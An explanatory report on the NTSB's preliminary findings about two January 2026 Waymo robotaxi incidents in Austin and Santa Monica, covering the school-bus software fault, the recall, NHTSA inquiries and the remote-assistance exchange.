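# The NTSB's preliminary findings on two Waymo incidents of January 2026

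## What the NTSB published in March 2026 and how to read it

On 3 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, published preliminary findings on two incidents involving driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated both cars. Both were 2024 Jaguar I-Paces with no one on board, running the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car.

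The earlier incident happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a human worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals, meaning flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (the stop sign that swings out from the side). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

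On 23 January, another Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, as she was crossing the street mid-block near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Neither preliminary finding assigns a cause or blame. Both warn that the information is "preliminary and subject to change". The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of both events to determine the probable cause of each, its formal conclusion about why an event happened. The warning covers small errors like one on the Austin page, where a footnote lists the car's software "at the time of the crash" although, according to the main text, no crash occurred. The same sentence appears on the Santa Monica page, which does describe a crash.

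Press coverage did not always stay within these limits. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) did, since the NTSB described the Austin event as a violation of Texas law. Two days later, the trade publication School Bus Fleet (2026) wrote that investigators had reported that a remote assistance error "allowed" the car to pass the bus, which goes further than the NTSB did. The board described a sequence in which the software sent a question, a remote worker replied, and the car moved. The reply was wrong on the facts the board reported, because the bus was displaying its lights and stop arms. Whether the reply was the cause, or one of several, depends on questions the board left open, such as what the worker could see, why the software needed remote help, and why a one-word answer was enough to set the car moving while the stop arms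 were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) kept to the sequence of events, which is the safer way to cover a preliminary report.

The NTSB cited video for the vehicles' movements in both incidents. The Santa Monica video came from a school surveillance camera and the Waymo car. In Austin, the bus had several external cameras, but none of them could have recorded the question and the reply, and the NTSB gave no source for their wording.

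### Level 4 and remote assistance

The NTSB took its technical terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard known as J3016 and written by SAE International, an association of engineers. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive everywhere a typical human could).

The levels are defined in terms of the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include deciding where to go or when. An ADS is a system that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis, which puts it at Level 3, 4 or 5.

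Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in how they handle a problem on the road. A Level 3 system may need a human to take over, so someone able to drive has to stay ready. A Level 4 system must handle the problem without human help and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. For example, it might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and park. Everyone in the car is a passenger, so they can all sleep.

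A Level 4 system does all this only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. The NTSB's footnote refers to "geofenced areas or conditions", and the SAE definition covers weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic, as well as geography. One SAE example is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A domain can therefore shrink even if its boundary on the map stays the same. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggested that state regulators might exclude certain situations from an operator's domain after repeated dangerous driving. The NTSB did not describe the operational design domain of Waymo's system on either page.

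The board also attributed the Level 4 label to the company, writing that "Waymo refers to this system as" Level 4. The attribution makes sense because SAE International holds that no practical test can verify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. Poor performance does not automatically lower it, so a Level 4 car that drives past a loading school bus is still Level 4. SAE International also warns against treating the level as a safety rating.

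Remote assistance is the term that matters most for Austin. SAE International defines it as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

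In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, compared the two in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), using the example of a double-parked vehicle that a car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If a person in the operations centre steers the car round it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and in Wendling's account the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the car counts as Level 4. Wendling called this one of the "thorniest issues" in the 2021 revision.

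The exchange in Austin followed the same pattern as the bag example. The car stopped, a human gave an opinion about what was in front of it, and the car moved off under its own control. In SAE's terms, the software was performing the entire driving task when the car pulled away, even though a human had just given it the wrong answer. This settles only the terminology, and SAE International cautions that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have other meanings in law.

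### The Texas school bus law

Section 545.454 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* makes an engaged ADS the operator of the vehicle, including when judging whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, where the state has authorised a company to run driverless vehicles commercially, to that company. The legislature based its definition of Level 4 on the April 2021 edition of J3016, which the NTSB also cites.

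The rule on school buses is in section 545.066. It covers anyone who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is operating its visual signals, the driver must stop before reaching it. The driver may then proceed only when one of these things happens:

- the bus moves off again;
- the bus driver signals the other driver to go ahead;
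- the visual signals stop.

The list does not include advice from a remote assistant. The Waymo car had stopped, as the first half of the rule requires, so the NTSB's summary of the offence includes a failure to "remain stopped".

A driver does not have to stop, however, for a bus on a separate roadway, and on a controlled-access highway a driver may pass a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians cannot cross. Under the statute, roadways are separate only if they are divided by a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly marked section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane in the middle does not make them separate.

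East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane, and the NTSB described it as non-divided. The bus was heading west and the Waymo car east. Because the street is non-divided, section 545.066 required drivers in both directions to stop. Several human drivers also passed the bus that morning, and a driver might not realize that the law applies to a bus on the far side of a five-lane street.

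A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000, and from the second conviction onward a court may also suspend the person's driving licence for up to six months. The offence becomes more serious if somebody suffers serious bodily injury. Licence suspension has little effect on driverless cars, because Texas does not require a licence to operate one while its ADS is engaged. However, under section 545.459, which took effect in September 2025, the state's motor vehicle department can restrict or suspend a company's authorisation if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. The statute ties endangerment to serious bodily injury that has happened or is likely. The department first gives the company notice and time to correct the problem. Cities and other political subdivisions cannot do this, because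 the code bars them from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

### How an NTSB investigation works

The NTSB opened its Austin investigation on 23 January 2026, the same day as the Santa Monica crash, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted. The trade site EVMagz reported that it was the board's first investigation of Waymo and covered more than 20 incidents in Austin. The board chose to describe the 12 January incident in detail, but the investigation still covers the other similar incidents involving the district's buses. Both EVMagz and Koopman expected a preliminary report within 30 days, but it took 39.

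Some of Waymo's supporters argued that the investigation was excessive because nobody was hurt. Koopman, who is critical of the company's handling of the problem, replied that such events fall within the NTSB's scope and that it had made recommendations about school buses before. His stronger argument is that a public investigation lets other companies and regulators learn from a fault that Waymo could find and fix in private.

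The board has about 400 employees and relies for expertise on outside organisations, which it designates as "parties" to an investigation. Waymo is a party to both investigations. The other parties include the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which operated the bus, in the Austin case and the Santa Monica Police Department in the Santa Monica case. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, welcomed the Austin investigation as a chance to give the board "transparent insights into our safety-first approach".

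The NTSB's *The Party System* limits what a company like Waymo can do when it helps investigate itself. The people it sends must have relevant technical knowledge, cannot hold a legal or litigation role, and report to the NTSB. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy before these go into a public file, which gives Waymo real influence on the factual record. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they may submit proposed findings and recommendations, which also go into the file.

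After gathering facts, the NTSB analyzes them and then determines probable cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation*, the board may find one probable cause or several, which is one more reason not to settle on the Michigan worker's answer as the cause in advance. The board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In guidance for accident investigations, the NTSB (2024) explained that they vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. In some cases the head of the relevant office approves the report instead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, which for Austin means between January 2027 and January 2028.

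Even the final report will not determine who was legally at fault. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members deal with the board after crop-duster crashes, explains in *NTSB Investigation Process* that the board's investigations are fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The board also does not investigate crimes.

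The NTSB can make recommendations, but nobody has to comply with them. It addresses each one to a particular body, such as a manufacturer, a regulator or a school district, and then tracks the response. In 2021, Koopman listed six recommendations, going back to 2015, on which the NTSB had rated the responses of federal transport authorities unacceptable. Some of those ratings may have changed since, but the list suggests how little effect a recommendation can have.

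The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two completed cases. One concerned a low-speed shuttle that crashed in Las Vegas in November 2017, on its first day of test operation with passengers. The better-known case is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle with a safety driver aboard struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. Besides the software, the Tempe investigators examined how the company supervised its safety driver, its safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing. If they take a similar approach to Austin, the training and supervision of remote workers would be an obvious subject. Both older cases involved systems under development, whereas the two cars of January 2026 belonged to a working taxi service and had no human on board to intervene.

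### NHTSA's separate powers

The other federal agency involved is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. It investigates defects, and an investigation can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and repairs it. A software defect may be repaired with an update, without a visit to a garage.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes several types of defect investigation. A preliminary evaluation is an early look at a possible defect, and the agency tries to complete it within eight months. An engineering analysis is a longer study with a target of 18 months. A recall query follows a recall when there is doubt about whether the manufacturer's remedy was adequate or covered enough vehicles.

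NHTSA began investigating Waymo's conduct around school buses before the NTSB did. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025, and Waymo notified it of a recall on 10 December, a month before the Austin incident that the NTSB described. NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of the Santa Monica crash on 28 January 2026. Its proceedings serve different purposes from the NTSB's, and a result in one does not decide the other. For example, NHTSA could find a defect without explaining everything that happened on East Oltorf Street. The NTSB cannot order repairs, even if it explains the incident fully.

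On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote in its opening notice that it would assess whether the software update was adequate and identify why cars kept passing buses after it. The agency aims to finish within eight months, by July 2027.

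## August to December 2025: the software fault and the recall

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars had been passing school buses. Waymo completed the four-page NHTSA form and submitted it on 10 December 2025, after it had updated the cars. The explanation is therefore the manufacturer's own account, not a finding by NHTSA.

### How the fault worked

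Waymo had designed its ADS to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The ADS could move a Waymo car that was in the way of one, which makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull away from the kerb. According to Waymo, the feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble around school buses.

The software release of 20 August 2025 changed something else, the method by which the ADS predicts what other road users are about to do. A driverless car needs such predictions constantly, because it has to plan a path around where everybody else will be a few seconds later. With the new method in place, an encounter with a school bus could go like this:

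1. The car approached a bus that had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slowed down or stopped for it.
2. While the car was yielding, the ADS calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature then took effect, and the car drove on in order to get out of the way.
4. The bus was still showing its signals, so the car passed it illegally.

The mistake is in the second step. Waymo did not give a worked example or explain what the new method got wrong about the bus. The ADS may have expected the bus to pull away when it was going to remain stopped, but the recall report does not include that detail.

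On this account, the cars noticed the buses and began to yield, as they should have, but the less important aim of not blocking traffic then overrode their legal duty. The updated software prioritises staying still for a bus with active signals over making way. Waymo said the update also contained "other enhancements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses, but did not describe them.

Waymo acknowledged that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying stopped. It also wrote that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors and software for detecting people had kept working.

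### The Atlanta incident of 22 September

The public first saw the problem in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A woman filmed a driverless Waymo car going around a school bus that was letting children off, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. Nobody was injured.

The most precise description is in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice with which the agency opened its investigation. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of a bus to keep children from walking too close to the bumper. The Waymo car came from a side street at right angles to the bus, on the bus's right-hand side, where the students were getting off. It then made these moves:

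- It stopped.
- It turned briefly to the right, which kept it from running into the right front end of the bus.
- It turned left and crossed in front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm close to the students.
- It turned further left and drove down the road along the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm.

Waymo at first defended the car's behaviour, telling Reuters in a statement reprinted by The Washington Times (2025) that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign "were not visible", had driven slowly and had kept a safe distance from the children. The Austin station KXAN reported in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* that Waymo also said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was trying to leave, which NHTSA called a side street.

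The angle might explain why the car started the manoeuvre, since it began on the right side of the bus and a stop arm is on the left. But it does not explain why the car kept going once it had come round the front and was driving towards the stop arm.

In its recall report, Waymo wrote that on the same date, 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company later determined that this was the "first known event" resulting from the fault. The sources do not show that this was the Atlanta incident. Waymo named no city, and it described a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA described one that stopped. Waymo also credited the discovery to "field monitoring", meaning its own checks on cars in service, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

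These differences do not rule out a match. Waymo's monitoring could have picked up the event the woman filmed, and two people can easily describe a crawling car differently. But if it was the same event, Waymo explained it in two ways, saying in October that the car could not see the signals and in December that it had yielded to the bus and then tried to get out of the way. If there were two events, at least two Waymo cars passed school buses that Monday, and the recall report does not mention the one that prompted the federal investigation.

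### From the federal evaluation to the recall

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, based on that single media report. It estimated that 2,000 vehicles were running the software. Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA considered the likelihood of similar earlier incidents "high".

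The Austin cameras would later show that it was right about that. Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of the fleet's miles came from earlier versions of the software and therefore were not evidence that the current version was safe. The recall report supports this argument. A month after the fleet reached its 100 millionth mile, a change elsewhere in the code made a previously harmless feature hazardous. Waymo had deployed the August release broadly by mid-September, and its cars, driving two million miles a week, then covered about 14 million miles before the repair began.

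The Washington Times reported on 21 October that Waymo had responded to the opening of the evaluation by saying it had updated its fleet's software. This is hard to reconcile with the recall report, which lists no update from that month. According to the report, Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October, Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee decided to send out the repair as a "hotfix", an update outside the normal release schedule. The earlier statement may have referred to a different change, but if so, Waymo has not identified it.

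The day before the committee's decision, a lawyer for Austin ISD wrote to Waymo. NewsNation reported that the district's cameras had by then recorded 12 illegal passes, and that the letter asked the company to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. Koopman believes Waymo acted only once it came under public pressure. The dates are compatible with that but do not prove it, because Waymo did not say which day in October its engineers found the fault. They might have found it before NHTSA opened its file or after the district wrote.

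Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also told the district in writing that it had made "certain software updates" to improve performance around school buses.

Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year and asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school hours. The district's lawyers singled out a video of a car driving past a bus while a student was still in the road. According to NewsNation, this happened on South First Street, where the car stopped to let the student cross in front of it, then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane. Waymo told KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That could be true of the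 South First Street incident if the student had cleared the car's lane but not the street, but Texas law sets a much stricter standard.

NHTSA took up the district's letter within days. On 24 November the director of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the district had asked it to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then Waymo had finished updating every affected car but had not filed a recall.

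Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. The company announced the decision on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the November update was sufficient and would not suspend service. In a statement to NPR (2025), Peña said that Waymo was proud of its safety record.

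The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owned every vehicle and had no customers to notify. It had completed the repair on 17 November, more than three weeks before it submitted the form, so the recall itself did not change the cars.

The November software update and the December recall were the same repair, but several critics treated them as separate. Koopman counted three failures, "original, first fix, NHTSA recall", and Austin ISD complained in January that its buses were still not safe after both the update and the recall. Koopman's broader point, that Waymo had twice promised a fix, could still hold if the October statement counts as the first promise. The distinction matters for the recall query of November 2026 because most of the incidents under review came after Waymo said it had completed the remedy (Reuters, *US opens probe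 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

### What NHTSA asked in December

On 3 December, between Waymo's decision and its announcement, NHTSA sent the company a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), with answers due by 20 January 2026. A company that does not respond fully can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

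The agency defined the behaviour it was investigating more broadly than Waymo would a week later. Its definition covered any car that passed a school bus while the bus was preparing to load or unload, doing so or finishing, and any pass while the stop arm was out, whether or not the car had slowed down first. NHTSA's second description of the Atlanta incident shifted in the same direction. In October it wrote that the car "failed to remain stopped", and in December that it "failed to stop and remain stopped", with no mention of the initial stop.

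NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders don't have this figure, which is needed to turn a count of illegal passes into a failure rate. The agency asked about every relevant design change since March 2020, any change Waymo might make in the next 120 days, and how Waymo's software detects and classifies stopped buses. For each incident, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, and a brief explanation of the software's decisions.

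In its first question, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, and the criteria by which either the automated driving system or a remote worker decides that a car may go ahead. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents. The recall report, a week later, did not mention remote workers. NHTSA had raised remote assistance with Waymo almost six weeks before the Austin incident of 12 January.

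### Nineteen incidents and twelve citations

Austin ISD had recorded 12 incidents by its letter of 29 October. Waymo wrote in the recall report that it also knew of 12 citations related to the fault, which ran from 25 September to 14 November. The two sets cannot be the same, because Waymo's continues for two weeks after the district's letter.

| Who counted | Number | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
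| Austin ISD, as reported by NewsNation | 12 | start of school year to 29 October 2025 | passes that bus cameras recorded |
| Austin ISD | 19 | start of school year to 20 November 2025 | the same, including the first 12 |
| Waymo, in its report to NHTSA | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | citations that Waymo tied to the fault |

The district's 19 videos were taken between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. If the district sent Waymo a citation for each video, Waymo's list of 12 omits at least seven, and more if any of the 12 came from another city. Waymo did not explain the difference.

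Some of the missing incidents may have happened too early to be on Waymo's list. The district's period starts the day before the August release and five weeks before the first citation on that list. The district's average of 1.5 violations a week does not help to date the incidents, because it is just the total of 19 divided by the period's roughly twelve and a half weeks. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. The August release did not cause any that happened before 20 August. Waymo said its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which also suggests that its cars had sometimes done it before.

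Waymo may also have examined some of the Austin incidents and attributed them to another cause. If so, the hotfix's main change would not have fixed that cause.

The district's strongest complaint in November was that five of the 19 incidents had come after Waymo's letter of the 5th. It concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed was fair, because the district had understood from Waymo that the updates were already in place, when the company was only beginning a rollout that took another twelve days. The claim that the updates were not working as intended went beyond the evidence at the time. All five incidents happened by 14 November, while some of the fleet was still waiting for the hotfix, and nobody has published which software version the five cars were running. The district's letter also mentioned three violations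 the district had learned of since 18 November, but these had happened some days earlier.

The district's argument soon became stronger. Its police had counted a 20th citation by Monday 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo submitted its recall report nine days later, with a list of citations that still ended on 14 November.

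Austin accounts for so many of these incidents partly because its school buses have cameras. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* explained that the district has them on all 519 of its general and special education buses. The Atlanta incident of 22 September, by contrast, became known because a passer-by happened to film it. Koopman suspects that many more incidents took place in cities whose buses have no cameras, which is likely, though nobody can say how many.

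### Cars that never slowed down

Koopman did not accept Waymo's explanation of the fault, writing that it "simply does not match up with the videos". In many of them, he wrote, the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, and in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. He added that the cars that did stop and start again were generally not repositioning themselves to unblock the bus. They did not need to, because a school bus stays where it is until the driver has closed the door and switched off the signals.

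The last two points are weak evidence against Waymo's account. The company claimed that its software wrongly calculated that the cars were in the way, and to an outside observer such an error would look like a needless attempt to make way for a stationary bus.

The cars that never slowed are harder to reconcile with Waymo's description, which covers vehicles that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then proceeded. The description can be stretched to cover the car in the 22 September entry, which slowed to 5 mph without stopping, but a car that keeps its speed past the bus does not fit any ordinary reading of it. Perhaps the ADS could plan to stop and then drop the plan before the brakes had any visible effect, but Waymo did not suggest that this happened.

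Others besides Koopman have seen such cars. KXAN reviewed the district's videos and found that some Waymo cars did not stop, some stopped briefly and then went round the bus, and some drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms before halting abruptly beside it. Children were visible in six of the videos. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin ISD, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all before reaching it. The recall report describes cars stopping and then going, as at a stop sign. Halting halfway along the bus looks more like the result of detecting the signals late, although video from outside the car cannot show what the software was calculating.

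The fault in the recall report probably explains some of the incidents but not others. Waymo's figures are consistent with this, since the company tied only 12 citations to the fault when Austin alone had recorded 19 incidents. Koopman's accusation that Waymo told only part of the story is better supported than his claim that its explanation is wrong. Checking this would require matching the 12 citations to the videos, and neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published a list that does so.

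If there was a second fault, Waymo's cars could have kept passing school buses even if the hotfix had fully corrected the first. The unnamed "other enhancements" in the November software may have been an attempt to correct the second fault.

### The data collection in December

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a district car park and some of the district's buses. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff had done everything Waymo's people asked.

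He understood the purpose to be further testing of the cars' software, but in a statement to an Austin television station, quoted by Koopman, Waymo called it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned. A test would have shown whether the November software stopped for the buses, while data collection yields recordings that engineers can use to improve a later version. Waymo has not published results of either kind.

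Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests a problem beyond the fault in the recall report. In that report's account, the car yields to the bus before it makes its mistake, so Waymo would have had little need to study the lights to fix that fault alone. Using buses from several manufacturers and a range of light patterns would help with recognising that a bus is showing its signals in the first place. The question that a Waymo car sent to a remote worker on 12 January was also about recognition.

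Koopman doubted that more data would be enough. In end-to-end machine learning, engineers train a single system on driving data instead of building separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. Koopman has long predicted that this approach would do well in ordinary traffic but prove "unruly" when engineers tried to correct rare cases. He thought Waymo's effort to create extra training data for school buses might be an example of this problem. He acknowledged that this was speculation, because Waymo has not made clear how far it has moved to such a system, and the recall report refers only to a new method of prediction.

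Koopman's other reason applies however the software works. Waymo validated the August release before putting it on the road and later validated the hotfix, but its cars were still passing school buses. Koopman concluded that nobody should accept the next fix on the company's word. He wanted safety drivers in any car operating near school buses until Waymo had a solution that worked in practice, and he thought school districts were justified in wanting to watch the validation. Austin's staff watched for four hours in December, but Hafezizadeh said Waymo had "another two or three violations" afterward.

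## 12 January 2026: the school bus in Austin

The bus incident that the NTSB described in detail happened on a Monday morning, exactly eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its hotfix. Two days later, Austin ISD disclosed the violation in a statement that School Transportation News quoted. On 3 March, the NTSB added an account of the exchange with a remote worker.

### The order of events

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound 2025 Thomas Built bus was stopped in the right lane of the 1700 block of East Oltorf Street, picking up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side.

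The Waymo car was travelling east in the left through-lane, with the left-turn lane and one westbound lane between it and the bus. It approached the bus from the front, on the side opposite the door. The NTSB did not say how many students were boarding or whether any had to cross the street.

The NTSB gave this order of events:

1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles overtook the bus in the left westbound lane.
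3. The ADS sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, beside the stationary Waymo.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, a suburb of Detroit, replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
7. A passenger vehicle following the Waymo did the same.

Six vehicles therefore passed the bus, three heading west and three heading east, including the Waymo. The other five presumably had human drivers. Until the agent replied, the Waymo had behaved better than most of the traffic around it. The driver behind the Waymo may have seen it leave and assumed it was all right to go.

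The NTSB gave no clock times after 7:55. It did not say how long the Waymo waited, how long the agent took to reply, how far from the bus the Waymo stopped, or how fast it passed the bus.

The NTSB did not give a reason for the prompt. Reuters wrote that the other vehicles passing the bus "prompted" the Waymo to send its question to remote assistance. That is possible, because three cars passing a school bus might count as evidence that its signals are off, and they would also have crossed the Waymo's line of sight to the stop arms. But the NTSB gave only the order of events, and even that is slightly unclear. It wrote that the ADS contacted remote assistance "once stopped", which could mean before, during or after the three cars passed.

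The prompt does not prove that the automated driving system (ADS) was uncertain. Waymo described its practice in a letter of 17 February to Edward Markey, a US senator who was questioning seven companies about their remote workers. It said that the ADS contacts remote assistance in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", which Waymo considers a useful extra check (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The car on East Oltorf Street had stopped, so it was at least behaving as if the bus's signals might be active.

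### Comparison with the recalled fault

The car stopped for the bus and then set off again while the bus's signals were still active. This outward behavior matches the defect described in the recall report that Waymo had filed with NHTSA a month earlier.

The report's explanation fits this incident much less well. The recalled fault began with a miscalculation that the car was in the way, and required no human involvement. On 12 January, the ADS sent a question about the bus's signals, and the car moved after a human answered. Reuters mentioned Waymo's December explanation in its story on the new incident, so readers could easily assume it applied to both.

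The car was two lanes away and facing the other way, so it was not blocking the bus, but the recalled fault consisted of miscalculating exactly that. The fault could in principle have recurred at about the time the agent's reply arrived. The simpler interpretation is that the car was waiting for the reply and acted on it.

If so, the hotfix may have worked as designed without preventing the violation. Prioritizing staying still helps only if the ADS treats the signals as active. Once the ADS treated them as inactive, it may have handled the bus like any other stopped vehicle.

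The prompt for human confirmation might also have been part of the repair, as one of the unspecified "other enhancements" in the November software. There is no direct evidence for this. Waymo's records would show whether its cars had sent the same prompt before November. In December, NHTSA had asked the company how it designs and initiates changes to the remote assistance interface.

The difference affects the recall query of November 2026. Reuters described the query as concerning buses that Waymo cars passed "after initially slowing or stopping", which fits the 12 January incident well. But an investigator who checked only whether the hotfix had corrected the original miscalculation could conclude that it had and still be unable to explain this incident.

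### A mistake by the agent

The agent's answer was wrong, and several accounts treated that as the whole explanation. The strongest claim was in a School Bus Fleet headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined this, and the article itself ended by noting that the investigation was continuing and that the agency would determine the probable cause later.

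In *Waymo robotaxi fails to stop for school bus in Austin Texas*, Hernández Dalas (2026) writes that the vehicle "did exactly what it was supposed to do" by stopping and asking for help, until a human operator gave it the green light. The title is wrong, since the car did stop. The praise is too generous, because the car was also supposed to stay where it was. "Green light" is also inaccurate, because the prompt that the NTSB quoted was a factual question about the bus, not a request for permission to drive past it.

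It is still quite possible that the agent simply made a mistake. To judge that, investigators need to know what information the agent had, starting with the images. The NTSB did not say whether the agent saw live video or stills, or from which cameras. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still could catch them unlit. Stop arms stay visible once extended, but they swing out at right angles to the bus, so a car well ahead of the bus sees the face of the sign while a car alongside sees little more than its edge. Passing traffic could also have hidden them. If the images clearly showed two extended stop arms, carelessness or poor training becomes the likely explanation. If they showed a distant bus with a car in front of it, the agent's answer may have been reasonable, since nobody could have answered reliably from those pictures.

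The prompt's wording is another possible source of error. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" could answer either. An agent might also have been unsure which vehicle "this" referred to, depending on how the screen marked it. A recording of the agent's screen and Waymo's staff instructions for this prompt would help clarify both points.

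*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that followed Waymo's letter, raises two questions about the incident: whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had left the agent with outdated information.

The agent's licence is unlikely to be the problem. The staff's concern about licences was mainly with Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who need only a local one, and this agent was in Michigan. The question was also about what the agent could see. Knowledge of traffic law might still have mattered if the agent answered in the mistaken belief that a bus on the far side of a five-lane street did not require traffic to stop, but a licence would not rule out that mistake, given how many drivers passed the bus that morning.

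Ordinary delay is also a weak explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between the company's cars and its US centres. Including the time the agent needs to look and answer, the average total is "a matter of seconds", according to the letter to Markey. But the signals were still active when the Waymo drove past. A picture that was several seconds old would have misled the agent only if it dated from before the bus driver switched them on, and by then the Waymo had already stopped for the bus. A serious connection fault could have produced a much older or frozen picture. A median for the whole fleet can't rule that out, so investigators would need the timestamps for this exchange.

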